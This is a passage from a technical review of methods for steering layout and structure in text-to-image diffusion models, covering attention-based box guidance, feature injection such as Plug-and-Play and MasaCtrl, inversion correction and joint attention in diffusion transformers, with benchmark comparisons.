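The third influence is the starting noise. The prompts "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat" put the two animals in the same place when they share a seed. Forward guidance doesn't alter this noise, so a seed that favours the right side of the picture still does so when the edited map favours the left. Backward guidance changes the latent itself and can weaken that bias.

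Endo (2023), in *Masked-Attention Diffusion Guidance for Spatially Controlling Text-to-Image Generation*, gives as a further reason that a handmade map assigns one value to a whole region, whereas a trained model's attention varies by place and word. Endo first replaced the maps with constant values inside exact object outlines, then tried steering the latent instead, with a loss that rewarded attention inside the outline and penalised it outside. On 348 COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 2.0, the mean IoU between the outlines and the objects in the finished pictures was 0.330 for replacing the maps and 0.457 for steering the latent.

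This comparison supports Chen and colleagues' argument with a different base model and a different loss. Scores varied widely around the average, though, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 for both methods. Steering the latent with boxes instead of outlines gave a score of only 0.318, partly because the test still compared the objects with the exact outlines.

### Layers, steps, strength and noise

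Chen and colleagues tested the settings of backward guidance on 1,000 captions from Flickr30K Entities, a set of photographs whose captions link phrases to boxes. They measured layout by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds the right objects in boxes that sufficiently overlap the requested ones. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better.

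The choice of layers to guide makes a large difference. Guiding the first downsampling layers of the U-Net gave an mAP of 10.0, hardly better than the 8.7 without guidance, and guiding the last upsampling layers did no better. Guiding the middle block and the first upsampling block together worked best, at 16.7. These blocks have coarse attention maps, so the method is better suited to controlling an object's rough position than its exact outline.

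Most of the benefit comes early. Two guided steps raised the mAP to 13.7, five to 15.6 and ten to 16.7, while thirty steps brought it back to 15.3. Chen and colleagues suspect that continued updates push the latent away from the kind of latent that fits the prompt. Too much strength has a similar effect:

| Strength $\eta$ | mAP (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 8.7 | 76 |
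| 5 | 12.4 | 82.5 |
| 30 | 16.7 | 82.0 |
| 100 | 14.3 | 88.4 |
| 500 | 9.2 | 129.7 |

At a strength of 500, the layout score was almost back to its unguided level, and the pictures were much worse. A user therefore can't force an object into a box simply by increasing the strength. Endo also found that doubling the strength from its best value lowered the mean IoU from 0.457 to 0.442 and harmed quality. The best setting also depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues needed stronger guidance for "a sink above a bear", where the unguided model left out the bear.

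The starting noise makes some layouts more likely than others, so choosing it carefully also helps. Noise selection tries several noise patterns, runs a few guided steps on each, and continues with the one that has the lowest energy. On COCO captions, this raised the mAP from 33.6 to 35.7. The selection uses the same loss as the guidance, so it can rank seeds with little compute but doesn't provide independent evidence that the object is there.

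### Correct relations and missing objects

Chen and colleagues compare the two methods most clearly on VISOR, a test of spatial relations between two objects. Each prompt combines any two of COCO's 80 object types with one of four relations (left, right, above or below). The team sampled 1,000 prompts and gave each object half of the canvas as its box. They then used an object detector to find both objects in each picture and check their relation.

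| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Both objects present | Correct relation, among pictures with both | Both present and correct, among all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 27.4% | 59.8% | 16.4% |
| Forward | 25.9% | 90.7% | 23.5% |
| Forward, with start and padding tokens | 27.6% | 95.0% | 26.1% |
| Backward | 38.8% | 96.9% | 37.6% |
| Backward, with noise selection | 43.7% | 96.9% | 42.3% |

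In the last row, 96.9% is the share of pictures with the correct relation among those that contained both objects, and 42.3% is the share among all pictures. About 43.7% of pictures contained both objects, which gives the overall rate of 0.437 × 0.969 = 0.423. Most failures were missing objects. Of every 1,000 pictures, about 563 lacked at least one object, and only 14 had both in the wrong relation. For someone who asks for a dog to the left of a bus, the 42.3% is the relevant figure, because a picture without the dog does not meet the request.

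In the table, forward guidance positioned objects well when they appeared, at least in boxes as large as half the canvas, but it didn't make them appear more often. Backward guidance improved both placement and how often objects appeared. The extra objects may come from separating the two words' maps, since Tang and colleagues found that pictures often lacked an object when these maps overlapped heavily. Backward guidance still left out at least one object in more than half of the pictures. Many of the prompts pair things that seldom occur together, and Chen and colleagues show an example where the guided model failed to draw a fork and a carrot together.

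In a related comparison, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 received the prompt but no boxes. It included both objects in 63.9% of pictures, compared with 40.0% for Stable Diffusion with backward guidance. When both objects appeared, DALL-E 2 got the spatial relation right 59.3% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the guided model. The overall success rates were nearly the same, at 37.9% for DALL-E 2 and 38.8% for the guided model. Better placement roughly made up for a weaker base model, which suggests that a layout tool needs both accurate placement and a strong base model.

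### Making each object appear

Attend-and-Excite, a slightly earlier method, addresses missing objects directly. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, reasoned that an object can appear only if at least one part of the picture attends strongly to its word. Their loss looks for the highest value in each object's map and then concentrates on the object whose highest value is lowest:

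$$L = \max_{s}\left(1 - \max_u A_{us}\right)$$

If the map for "dog" peaks at 0.6 and the map for "cat" at 0.2, their losses are 0.4 and 0.8. The method changes the latent to strengthen "cat", and strengthens "dog" only if "dog" later becomes the weaker of the two. It doesn't specify where either animal should be.

Before taking the maximum, the method removes the start token, which otherwise absorbs much of the attention, and blurs each map. Without the blur, a single strong patch, such as a shape resembling an animal's leg, could satisfy the loss even if no whole object appeared. At three points early in the run, the method repeats the update until every object's peak reaches a minimum, first 0.05, then 0.5 and finally 0.8. The minimum rises gradually because too many updates at once can produce an incoherent picture. The method stops updating halfway through the 50 steps, since later steps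 no longer move objects.

Chefer and colleagues asked 65 people which of four methods best matched prompts such as "a cat and a dog". For pairs of animals, 90.7% of the answers favoured Attend-and-Excite and 2.3% favoured plain Stable Diffusion. For pairs that included an object, Attend-and-Excite received about 77%. Because people only compared the methods with each other, these votes don't measure how many of the winning pictures contained both things. Attend-and-Excite also produced less realistic results for unusual combinations, such as an elephant with a sombrero.

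### Other ways to describe the target

BoxDiff adds position and size to this kind of loss. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BoxDiff*, turn the box into a mask $M$, which is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and use only the $P$ strongest locations on each side of its border:

$$L_{\text{in}} = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum \mathrm{top}_P(A \cdot M), \qquad L_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum \mathrm{top}_P\big(A \cdot (1-M)\big)$$

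With the four weights from before and $P = 1$, the strongest weight inside the box is 0.2 and the strongest outside is 0.4, so the inner loss is 0.8 and the outer loss is 0.4. The inner loss depends on how strong the attention is as well as where it falls. If all four weights shrank to a tenth, the inner loss would rise to 0.98, while Chen and colleagues' energy would not change.

Xie and colleagues restrict the losses to the strongest locations because constraining the whole map could ruin the picture. A small dog in the middle of a large box could satisfy both losses, so they add a third, the corner constraint. It takes the maximum of the map along each row and column and compares these profiles with the box's own near its corners, which encourages the object to fill the box.

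To move an existing object without redrawing the scene, Epstein, Jabri and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Self-Guidance for Controllable Image Generation*, compute several of the object's properties from inside the model. Its position is the centre of mass of its attention map. Applying a soft threshold to the map gives the object's shape, and the sum of the thresholded map gives its size. Its appearance is the average of the network's internal features over that shape. A loss can target a change in one property while keeping the others as they were in the original picture. The method adds the gradient of this loss to the noise prediction at each step, alongside classifier-free guidance.

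With the four locations numbered 1 to 4, the centre of mass is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.0. Moving it to the middle of the box means lowering it to 1.5. However, a centre of mass at 1.5 doesn't guarantee that all the attention is inside the box. Attention with five sixths at location 1 and one sixth at location 4 has the same centre. This is one reason to control size or shape as well.

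Epstein and colleagues moved and resized objects in images from Google's Imagen model, and transferred an object's appearance from a single photograph. But position, size and appearance were hard to separate. Strong guidance on appearance also pulled the object towards its old position, and guiding the shapes associated with all the words in the prompt sometimes brought back the old appearance. Some interacting objects shared so much attention that the method couldn't control them independently. The method also can't steer an object that the prompt doesn't name.

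### Combining both kinds of guidance

Forward and backward guidance have different side effects, so a weak dose of each may work better than a strong dose of one. Patel and Serkh (2024), in *Enhancing Image Layout Control with Loss-Guided Diffusion Models*, tested this with a method they call iLGD (injection loss guidance). The injection half adds a bonus to the attention scores inside the box before the softmax:

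$$A' = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top + \nu_t m}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside a word's box and 0 elsewhere, and the bonus $\nu_t$ shrinks as the noise decreases. The softmax is applied last, so the weights sum to 1 without renormalization. A mild loss on the attention maps also steers the noise prediction, and it continues to do so for some steps after the injection stops.

Injection late in the run gave pictures a cartoon-like look, while a strong loss produced unnatural contrast and saturation. Injection alone usually put something in each box, but sometimes the wrong thing. One picture had a tree stump where the cat should have been, and another had a hand in place of a donut. Adding the loss helped to produce the right object in these cases; the stump, for example, became a cat.

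On 200 pairs of prompts and boxes with Stable Diffusion 1.4, combining injection with the loss reached an average precision of 20.2 out of 100, compared with 13.6 for injection alone and 5.5 for the loss alone. Injection did better than the loss here, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues and Endo found, but Patel and Serkh changed the maps differently and used a simpler loss. How a method changes the maps or defines the loss may therefore matter as much as whether it is forward or backward. The combined method was still sensitive to the seed.

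Their results for other groups' methods differ sharply from Chen and colleagues' own:

| Method | Chen and colleagues, COCO, IoU of at least 0.3 | Patel and Serkh, IoU of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward guidance | 35.7 | 11.8 |
| BoxDiff | 24.1 | 19.2 |
| MultiDiffusion | 22.3 | 41.1 |

MultiDiffusion denoises each region with its own prompt and merges the results. It came last of the three in one test and first by a wide margin in the other, where it also tended to produce pictures that looked cut and pasted. The tests used different prompts, boxes and base models, and the second required a tighter fit. Each test also came from researchers presenting a rival method. The results show that all these methods can influence layout, but they don't establish a stable ranking.

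### Benchmarks from outside

In *7Bench*, Izzo, Parolari and colleagues (2025) at the University of Padua compared several of these methods without including one of their own. They wrote 224 prompts with boxes, divided equally among seven kinds of difficulty, and generated 16 pictures per prompt with each model. They scored text and layout separately. For the text score, a model answers questions about the picture, such as whether it contains a dog. For the layout score, a detector finds each object, and the share of objects that pass an IoU threshold is averaged over a series of thresholds, which gives a value close to the mean IoU.

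Text scores ranged from about 0.55 to 0.9, but layout scores ranged only from about 0.05 to 0.5. The methods did worst on boxes that covered 3% to 10% of the picture, and scores fell as the number of objects rose. Izzo and colleagues found that backward guidance on plain Stable Diffusion followed the boxes less closely than methods based on GLIGEN, a model with extra layers trained to use boxes as input.

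A much larger comparison followed in April 2026. Parolari, Faccioli and Ballan (2026), in *Benchmarking Layout-Guided Diffusion Models through Unified Semantic-Spatial Evaluation*, generated about 319,000 pictures with six models. Their closed set, C-Bench, has 3,328 artificial prompts with up to four objects and automatically placed boxes. The open set, O-Bench, takes 3,319 captions and their boxes from Flickr30K Entities. To rank the models they combine the text and layout scores into a harmonic mean:

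$$s = \frac{2\, s_{\text{text}}\, s_{\text{layout}}}{s_{\text{text}} + s_{\text{layout}}}$$

The harmonic mean of two unequal scores is lower than their ordinary average. A model with a text score of 0.8 and a layout score of 0.25 would get 0.38 rather than 0.525.

| Model | Training on boxes | C-Bench | O-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIGC | yes | 0.708 | 0.755 |
| BoxDiff on GLIGEN | yes, in GLIGEN | 0.654 | 0.741 |
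| GLIGEN | yes | 0.614 | 0.752 |
| Attention Refocusing on GLIGEN | yes, in GLIGEN | 0.607 | 0.731 |
| Cross-attention guidance on Stable Diffusion | no | 0.375 | 0.537 |
| Stable Diffusion, which ignores the boxes | no | 0.252 | 0.451 |

On C-Bench, the cross-attention guidance of Chen and colleagues clearly improved on plain Stable Diffusion but closed only about a quarter of the gap to MIGC. Its text score was good, but its layout score was poor. This is compatible with its 96.9% on VISOR, because a picture passes VISOR if both objects appear in the correct relation, while C-Bench measures how closely each object matches its own box. Attention guidance is much better at putting a dog somewhere on the left than at fitting it to a particular box.

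BoxDiff placed second on C-Bench, but it ran on top of GLIGEN, so the ranking is little evidence of how well BoxDiff works alone. Compared with GLIGEN alone, it scored 0.04 higher on the closed set and 0.01 lower on the open set. Attention Refocusing, another method that needs no training of its own, scored slightly below GLIGEN on both. Chen and colleagues had also found that adding backward guidance to GLIGEN raised mAP on COCO only slightly, from 62.8 to 65.1. If a model is already trained to follow boxes, steering its attention appears to improve placement little. Steering can also be slow, as BoxDiff took 7.81 GPU-days for the open set, or about 25 seconds per picture.

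### Newer models and training for layout

Although Parolari and colleagues published their benchmark in 2026, the models in it date from 2022 to 2024 and produced images of only 512 by 512 pixels. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing the methods than for judging what current image models can do.

Attention losses are still used for specialised work. *RSGen* (2026), a method for generating satellite and aerial images, changes a U-Net's latent using a loss on both cross-attention and self-attention. It balances the loss by box size because the optimisation otherwise favours large boxes. It uses this guidance in addition to fine-tuning on layouts.

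For recent general-purpose models, the strongest layout results come from training. *Unlocking Spatial Grounding in Flow-Matching Models via SNR Tuning* (2026) describes a version of FLUX.2 fine-tuned for ten passes over COCO with a shifted mix of noise levels. The model receives the layout only through the text prompt. It reached an average precision of 84.7 out of 100 at an IoU of 0.5, and 61.8 on the overall measure. These scores aren't directly comparable with Patel and Serkh's, because the prompts and scoring differ. But they support the paper's conclusion that the architecture doesn't prevent precise placement, and that ordinary models lack this skill because of their training.

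Even trained layout models often misplace objects in crowded scenes. *OverLay++* (2026) tested two such models, both based on Stable Diffusion 3, on DenseLayout, a benchmark with many objects per picture. Extra training on overlapping boxes raised EliGen's mean IoU from 45.8% to 46.9% and SiamLayout's from 15.5% to 17.1%. A tool that has to place a dog among a dozen other objects therefore can't rely on a trained model to put every object in its box. On transformer models, the tool can also use masks in joint attention to restrict which tokens attend to one another.

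## Copying structure through self-attention and internal features

A box specifies roughly where a dog should be, but not its pose or outline. A user who has a picture with the right composition can copy that composition instead. Feature injection does this by replacing some of the model's internal features or attention maps with ones recorded from the picture. The cross-attention maps that Prompt-to-Prompt copies contain little information about parts the prompt doesn't mention, such as the dog's legs. Self-attention maps and intermediate features hold finer detail, so copying them preserves shapes better, but it can also carry over colours and objects the user didn't want.

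### Plug-and-Play, step by step

Tumanyan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation*, take the layout from an existing picture, the guidance image, and the appearance from a new prompt. Given a photograph of a horse and a prompt for a robot horse, Plug-and-Play works as follows:

1. Invert the photograph with an empty prompt to get its starting noise.
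2. Start the new picture from exactly the same noise.
3. At each of the 50 sampling steps, run the denoiser on the photograph's own noisy latent, again with an empty prompt. Record the features of layer 4 in the U-Net's decoder (the half of the U-Net that enlarges the latent again) and the self-attention maps of all the decoder layers.
4. Run the denoiser on the new picture's latent with the new prompt, but overwrite its layer-4 features and self-attention maps with the recorded ones.
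5. Stop copying the self-attention maps after step 25 and the features after step 40, and let the model finish on its own.

The method does not change cross-attention, so every image location still attends to the new prompt. The self-attention layers combine the photograph's attention map with the new picture's value vectors, so the robot can be metallic and still have the horse's shape.

Copying works only if the new picture starts from the same noise as the original. A U-Net passes features from its first half directly to its second half, and the copied layer-4 features have to fit them. Tumanyan and colleagues generated 100 pictures from ten prompts and ten noise seeds and compared the first-half features at the start of the run. These features varied much less when only the prompt changed than when only the seed changed, so they stay nearly compatible with the copied features under a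 new prompt but not under a new seed.

### Choosing what to copy

To choose the layers, Tumanyan and colleagues examined 20 pictures of human-like figures, some real and some generated. They reduced each decoder layer's features to three main components and displayed these as colours. The coarsest layer showed the figure as little more than a blob. In layer 4, legs, torsos and heads each had a similar colour across all the pictures, even though the figures looked very different. Deeper layers increasingly showed fine texture.

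Layer 4 thus seems to represent body parts without much of their appearance. However, copying it alone wasn't enough to keep the structure. Copying layers 4 to 11 did keep it, but shades of the original figure's red T-shirt and blue jeans appeared in the new picture, an effect called appearance leakage.

Self-attention maps can avoid the leakage because they record which locations resemble one another, such as all the locations on the jeans, without recording what those locations look like. Copying only the maps also failed, because nothing tied a group of similar locations to a particular body part, so the new figure was misaligned with the old one. Combining layer-4 features with self-attention maps gave the best balance between preserving structure and avoiding leakage.

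### Measuring structure and agreement with the prompt

Tumanyan and colleagues scored structure with DINO, the vision model that works without text. It divides a picture into patches and represents each patch by a vector. Let $S_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of patches $i$ and $j$. The structure distance compares these similarities before and after the edit:

$$D = \lVert S(\text{source}) - S(\text{new}) \rVert$$

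Two patches on the horse's body add nothing to $D$ if they resemble each other as closely after the edit as before, even though the horse is now made of metal. The CLIP score measures how well the new picture matches the new prompt. CLIP is a model that turns pictures and texts into vectors in a common space, and the score is the cosine similarity between their two vectors.

The main test set, Wild-TI2I, has 148 pairs of pictures and prompts, about half of them with real pictures from the web:

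| What the method copies | Structure distance, real pictures | CLIP score, real pictures | Structure distance, generated pictures | CLIP score, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-4 features only | 0.097 | 0.286 | 0.090 | 0.295 |
| Self-attention only | 0.090 | 0.288 | 0.084 | 0.297 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.282 | 0.048 | 0.289 |

Copying both preserves structure better, reducing the structure distance by 36% to 47%. It also slightly lowers the CLIP score, which measures agreement with the prompt, on both kinds of picture and on a second test set.

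Structure distance and CLIP score need to be considered together, because a method that returned the source unchanged would have a structure distance of zero, and one that ignored the source could have an excellent CLIP score. SDEdit, which partly noises a picture and then denoises it, kept the layout but barely changed the appearance when it added little noise. With much noise, it followed the prompt but damaged the layout. In Tumanyan and colleagues' comparison, Plug-and-Play preserved structure about as well as low-noise SDEdit and matched the prompt about as well as high-noise SDEdit.

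Prompt-to-Prompt also matched the prompt well on generated pictures but kept the layout less closely, even when it copied cross-attention at every step. In one example, it changed the number of ducks. On real pictures, however, it often stayed too close to the source's appearance. Tumanyan and colleagues suspect this happened because they inverted the picture with a text prompt, which forced them to use weak guidance afterwards.

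Two other methods in the comparison, DiffuseIT and VQGAN-CLIP, each optimise one of the two measures directly, so their good scores on that measure are weak evidence of good pictures. Ho and Salimans raised the same problem about classifier guidance.

### Queries, keys and values

Copying a self-attention map amounts to copying the queries and keys behind it. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MasaCtrl*, copy keys and values instead and keep the new picture's own queries. With the subscript $s$ marking what comes from the source, the outputs of the two kinds of self-attention layer are:

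$$\text{Plug-and-Play: } \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_s K_s^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V \qquad \text{MasaCtrl: } \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K_s^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V_s$$

Suppose one number in the value vectors stands for brownness. In the source picture, it is 0.9 on the dog and 0.1 on the grass. With a new prompt for a white dog, the values are 0.2 and 0.1. In the source picture, a location on the dog's back has attention weights of 0.8 on the dog and 0.2 on the grass. Plug-and-Play applies these weights to the new values, so the result at that location is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the new picture shows a mostly white dog in the old position.

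Now suppose we want the dog to lie down but stay brown, so that this location becomes mostly grass. With MasaCtrl, the location's new query might assign a weight of 0.3 to the source dog and 0.7 to the source grass, giving 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The weights follow the new pose, but the values they average all come from the source image.

MasaCtrl is therefore suited to edits that Plug-and-Play and Prompt-to-Prompt tend to prevent, such as making a sitting dog run while keeping it the same dog. If the dog and the background have similar colours, though, the new dog can pick up pieces of background. To avoid this, Cao and colleagues make a mask from the cross-attention map for the object's word and let locations on the new object attend only to the old object. The separation depends on how accurately a coarse 16 by 16 map locates the object.

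Keys and values from the source image supply appearance even when it doesn't suit the edit. *Improving Tuning-Free Real Image Editing with Proximal Guidance* (2023) describes an attempt to edit a picture of a cat into a jumping person. Without MasaCtrl, the model drew a jumping person unrelated to the source, and adding MasaCtrl made it draw the same person using features from the cat.

Copying queries can also copy unwanted content. Liu, Kumari and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Photomontage*, combine regions that a user selects from several generated pictures. When they injected the recorded queries of the main picture, a shadow from it remained in the composite, apparently because the queries encode shadows as part of the structure, just as they do the objects that cast them. When the model computed new queries there instead, it could adapt the structure near the seams.

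Kwon, Park and Ye (2024), in *Unified Editing of Panorama, 3D Scenes, and Videos Through Disentangled Self-Attention Injection*, edit a series of images, such as the frames of a video. They first edit one reference frame as Plug-and-Play does. Each other frame then takes its keys and values from the edited reference, so that the colours match. It takes its queries from its own original, because sharing the reference's features alone could erase its structure.

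### Free-Prompt-Editing

Liu and colleagues, who recognised animals and colours from cross-attention maps, also introduced an editing method called Free-Prompt-Editing. The method copies only self-attention maps, because cross-attention maps carry the old object's identity. It needs no description of the source picture, whereas Prompt-to-Prompt needs an old and a new prompt whose words correspond.

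Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 self-attention layers, which Liu and colleagues number in order through the whole U-Net. (Plug-and-Play's "layer 4" is a different layer, because that numbering covers only the decoder.) Copying the maps in all 16 layers kept the structure but hindered the edit, and copying none gave the picture the prompt alone would have produced. After comparing example pictures, Liu and colleagues chose to copy the maps in layers 4 to 14 as a compromise.

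They evaluated the method with the CLIP score, here multiplied by 100, and with a directional version of it. If $E$ is CLIP's vector for a picture or text, the directional score is

$$\cos\big(E(\text{new picture}) - E(\text{source}),\; E(\text{new prompt}) - E(\text{old prompt})\big)$$

It is high when the picture changed in the same direction as the wording. These are the results on Wild-TI2I:

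| Method | CLIP score, real pictures | Directional score, real pictures | Directional score, generated pictures | Seconds per real picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDEdit, noise 0.5 | 27.48 | 0.122 | not tested | 2.6 |
| SDEdit, noise 0.75 | 29.79 | 0.201 | not tested | 3.4 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 28.42 | 0.193 | 0.280 | 55.3 |
| Plug-and-Play | 28.46 | 0.202 | 0.284 | 384.3 |
| MasaCtrl | 29.33 | 0.210 | 0.347 | 10.9 |
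| Free-Prompt-Editing | 29.04 | 0.223 | 0.312 | 10.8 |

Free-Prompt-Editing had the best directional score on real pictures, but MasaCtrl scored higher on generated ones, although Liu and colleagues write that their method, Free-Prompt-Editing, leads on both. It was also about 36 times faster than Plug-and-Play. On 3,321 colour changes to photographs of cars, Free-Prompt-Editing had a directional score of 0.261 against 0.229 for Prompt-to-Prompt, which tended to leave white cars white. When Prompt-to-Prompt turned generated sheep into leopards or giraffes, the new animals still looked partly like sheep.

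Free-Prompt-Editing copies only self-attention, which Tumanyan and colleagues had found insufficient. One possible reason for the different findings is that it copies from layers 4 to 14, which include part of the U-Net's first half, while Plug-and-Play leaves that half unchanged. The choice of measure may also explain the difference. The directional score doesn't compare positions or shapes, although Liu and colleagues read a high score as a sign of preserved structure. Unrelated changes may lower the score, but only to the extent that they change CLIP's vector. Without a structure distance for Free-Prompt-Editing, the two findings don't clearly contradict each other.

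### When to start and stop copying

Plug-and-Play copies from the first step and stops before the end. By default, MasaCtrl waits for four of the 50 steps, then copies keys and values until the end, and only from the tenth layer on. The timing differs because layout forms early. Plug-and-Play preserves layout, so it has to act early, while MasaCtrl preserves appearance and has to let the new layout form first.

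If MasaCtrl started copying at the first step, it reproduced the source almost exactly, without adopting the requested pose. If it started too late, the picture looked as if nothing had been copied. When an extra pose-control network fixed the layout sooner, Cao and colleagues could start copying after two steps instead of four.

Free-Prompt-Editing has a similar range. Copying self-attention for only 10% of the steps had almost no effect, while copying it in all layers for 90% of the steps nearly reproduced the source. Copying in layers 4 to 14 for 40% to 80% of the steps worked best. Kwon and colleagues found that copying throughout the run also clearly reduced image quality, so they phase it out.

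These settings trade fidelity to the source against adherence to the prompt, and the best balance depends on the picture. For plain silhouettes, for example, Tumanyan and colleagues stopped copying features at step 25 instead of 40. They found their values by looking at results, and nothing inside the model indicates that copying has gone on too long.

### Inversion error

A picture that the model generated itself comes with its starting noise, but for a photograph, the noise has to come from inversion. Solving the DDIM step for the noisier latent gives

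$$z_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}\, z_{t-1} + \left(\sigma_t - \frac{\alpha_t\,\sigma_{t-1}}{\alpha_{t-1}}\right)\hat\epsilon(z_t)$$

The formula requires the noise predicted at $z_t$, but $z_t$ is the latent that inversion has to compute, so DDIM inversion uses the prediction at $z_{t-1}$ instead. This causes a small error at each step, and smaller steps reduce it. Plug-and-Play takes 1,000 steps to invert a photograph.

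Classifier-free guidance causes a larger error. Kang, Galim and Koo (2024) explain in *Eta Inversion* that the reconstruction error is negligible at a guidance scale of 1, which switches guidance off, but builds up at 7.5, a typical setting for Stable Diffusion. The reconstruction then drifts from the photograph, so the features copied from it are wrong. The inverted noise also no longer resembles the Gaussian noise the model normally starts from, so edits can have unpredictable results.

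Null-text inversion reduces the drift by adjusting the empty prompt's embedding, which takes 148 seconds per picture. *Direct Inversion* (Ju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler remedy. Most editing methods run two branches, one that reproduces the source and one that makes the edit. At each step, Ju and colleagues compare the source branch's latent with the one stored during inversion and add the difference back. The source branch then reproduces the photograph exactly, and the editing branch is unchanged except that it receives more accurate features. The whole edit takes 28 seconds.

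They tested this on PIE-Bench, their set of 700 pictures covering ten kinds of edit. Each picture has a hand-drawn mask of the area that should change. The table lists structure distances multiplied by 1,000 and CLIP scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | Structure distance, plain inversion | Structure distance, corrected | CLIP score in the edited area, plain | CLIP score in the edited area, corrected |
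|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 69.4 | 11.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| MasaCtrl | 28.4 | 24.7 | 21.2 | 21.4 |
| Plug-and-Play | 28.2 | 24.3 | 22.6 | 22.6 |

Plug-and-Play preserves structure far better than Prompt-to-Prompt with plain inversion, but Prompt-to-Prompt is clearly ahead once the correction is applied. Much of Plug-and-Play's apparent advantage on photographs may therefore come from its tolerance of bad inversion. Its advantage on generated pictures needs another explanation, because Tumanyan and colleagues used those to rule out inversion error. PIE-Bench also includes many local edits, which may suit Prompt-to-Prompt better than complete changes of appearance do.

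A similar correction to the editing branch reduced the structure distance further, to 9.9, but the CLIP score in the edited area fell from 22.1 to 20.3. Kang and colleagues likewise warn that methods with perfect reconstruction often leave the edited picture too similar to the source. Their method adds new noise to the object being edited, mostly in the early steps, to help it change.

Preserving the source's structure can still conflict with the requested edit in newer models. Lu, Guo and Guo (2026), in *Consistent-Inversion*, point out that inverted noise still contains some of the source's structure, which helps to preserve the layout but biases the edit towards the old content. At a few early steps, their method takes the edited latent back to noise under the new prompt and then denoises it under the old one. It adds part of any difference between the stored source latent and the result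 to the edited latent. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a transformer, this lowered the structure distance on PIE-Bench from 0.0656 to 0.0631 and the squared pixel error by 21%, with almost no change in the CLIP score. Lu and colleagues advise weaker correction when an edit changes the viewpoint, the layout or the number of objects, because the correction could suppress the requested change.

Their baselines also show that the CLIP score is a poor measure of damage to a picture. Plain inversion had a structure distance about a third larger than Direct Inversion's (0.0884 against 0.0656) and changed the background much more, but the two methods' CLIP scores were nearly identical (0.3266 and 0.3278).

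### Copied structure as a content constraint

To place a dog in a given box with feature injection, a user needs a source picture with something dog-shaped in the right place. With such a source, the method can set the dog's position and outline more precisely than a box-based attention loss can. The prompt has to determine what fills the outline, and if it conflicts with the copied features, the result may be a mixture, like the leopard that still looks like a sheep.

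Plug-and-Play fails on segmentation masks with arbitrary colours, so the user can't paint a coloured rectangle and use it as the source. The method relies on the model recognising corresponding parts in the source and the new picture. It can use silhouettes with the help of negative guidance, which pushes the result away from a description of the source. Negative guidance also reduces appearance leakage, but it weakens the constraint on shape, raising the structure distance from 0.033 to 0.048 on the generated pictures in Wild-TI2I.

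MasaCtrl is also limited to reusing what the source image contains. In one failure that Cao and colleagues report, a person's new pose exposed a palm that the source didn't show, and the model drew a malformed hand. MasaCtrl also depends on the prompt for the new layout, so it can't produce a pose that the underlying model can't draw.

The published scores don't show how often such failures occur. They are averages over whole pictures or edited areas, and a picture with the wrong number of ducks can still have a good CLIP score. Tumanyan and colleagues use LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, and count a larger difference from the source as better because they want the appearance to change, whereas PIE-Bench uses LPIPS to check that the background stays the same, so lower is better. Testing a layout tool would need a detector to count how many finished pictures have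 a dog in the box, as the VISOR test does for spatial relations.

Feature injection adds a risk for a constraint such as "no nudity", because forbidden content can enter through the source picture as well as the prompt. A prompt filter would accept "a marble statue in a garden" even if the copied features came from a nude photograph. Plug-and-Play would probably keep the body's outline, and MasaCtrl could also bring back skin texture. A service that accepts source pictures therefore has to check the prompts and also check the pictures, including for deliberate tampering. It still has to check the result, since the model can add forbidden content that appears in neither the prompt nor the source picture.

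## Steering transformer models with joint attention

Prompt-to-Prompt, box guidance and Plug-and-Play all edit layers that a multimodal diffusion transformer doesn't have. In a U-Net, a method can change cross-attention without changing self-attention, or the reverse. Joint attention combines the two and also updates the prompt's vectors, so editing one part of it can have side effects elsewhere, and blocking one path between a word and the picture may leave others open.

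### Four blocks in one matrix

With the text and image tokens stacked, the attention scores form four blocks. Each row belongs to a token that receives information and each column to a token that supplies it:

$$QK^\top = \begin{bmatrix} Q_{txt}K_{txt}^\top & Q_{txt}K_{img}^\top \\ Q_{img}K_{txt}^\top & Q_{img}K_{img}^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, examined what each block does in FLUX.1 and the Stable Diffusion 3 models. (They name the two mixed blocks the other way round.)

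| Block | What it contains | Effect of editing it |
|---|---|---|
| Image to image | Layout and shapes, like self-attention in a U-Net | Copying it preserves the source's geometry |
| Image to text | Where each word applies, like cross-attention | Blocking it keeps a word out of a region |
| Text to image | What each word takes in from the picture | Blocking it stops a word from absorbing other regions |
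| Text to text | Mostly each token's link to itself | Copying it between different prompts can mix up their words |

In one test, researchers copied blocks of the attention matrix from a run with the prompt "a photo-realistic bear dancing in the mountain" into a run with an empty prompt. Copying the image-to-image block alone preserved the layout, while copying the text-to-text block had almost no effect. Copying the whole matrix produced the image closest to the original.

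Both mixed blocks can show where a word applies, but the image-to-text block gives clearer maps. In the text-to-image block, the weights from "dog" to all image locations sum to at most 1, so if the dog covers 1,000 locations, they get an average of at most 0.001 each. In the image-to-text block, each location has its own row, so all 1,000 can give "dog" a high weight.

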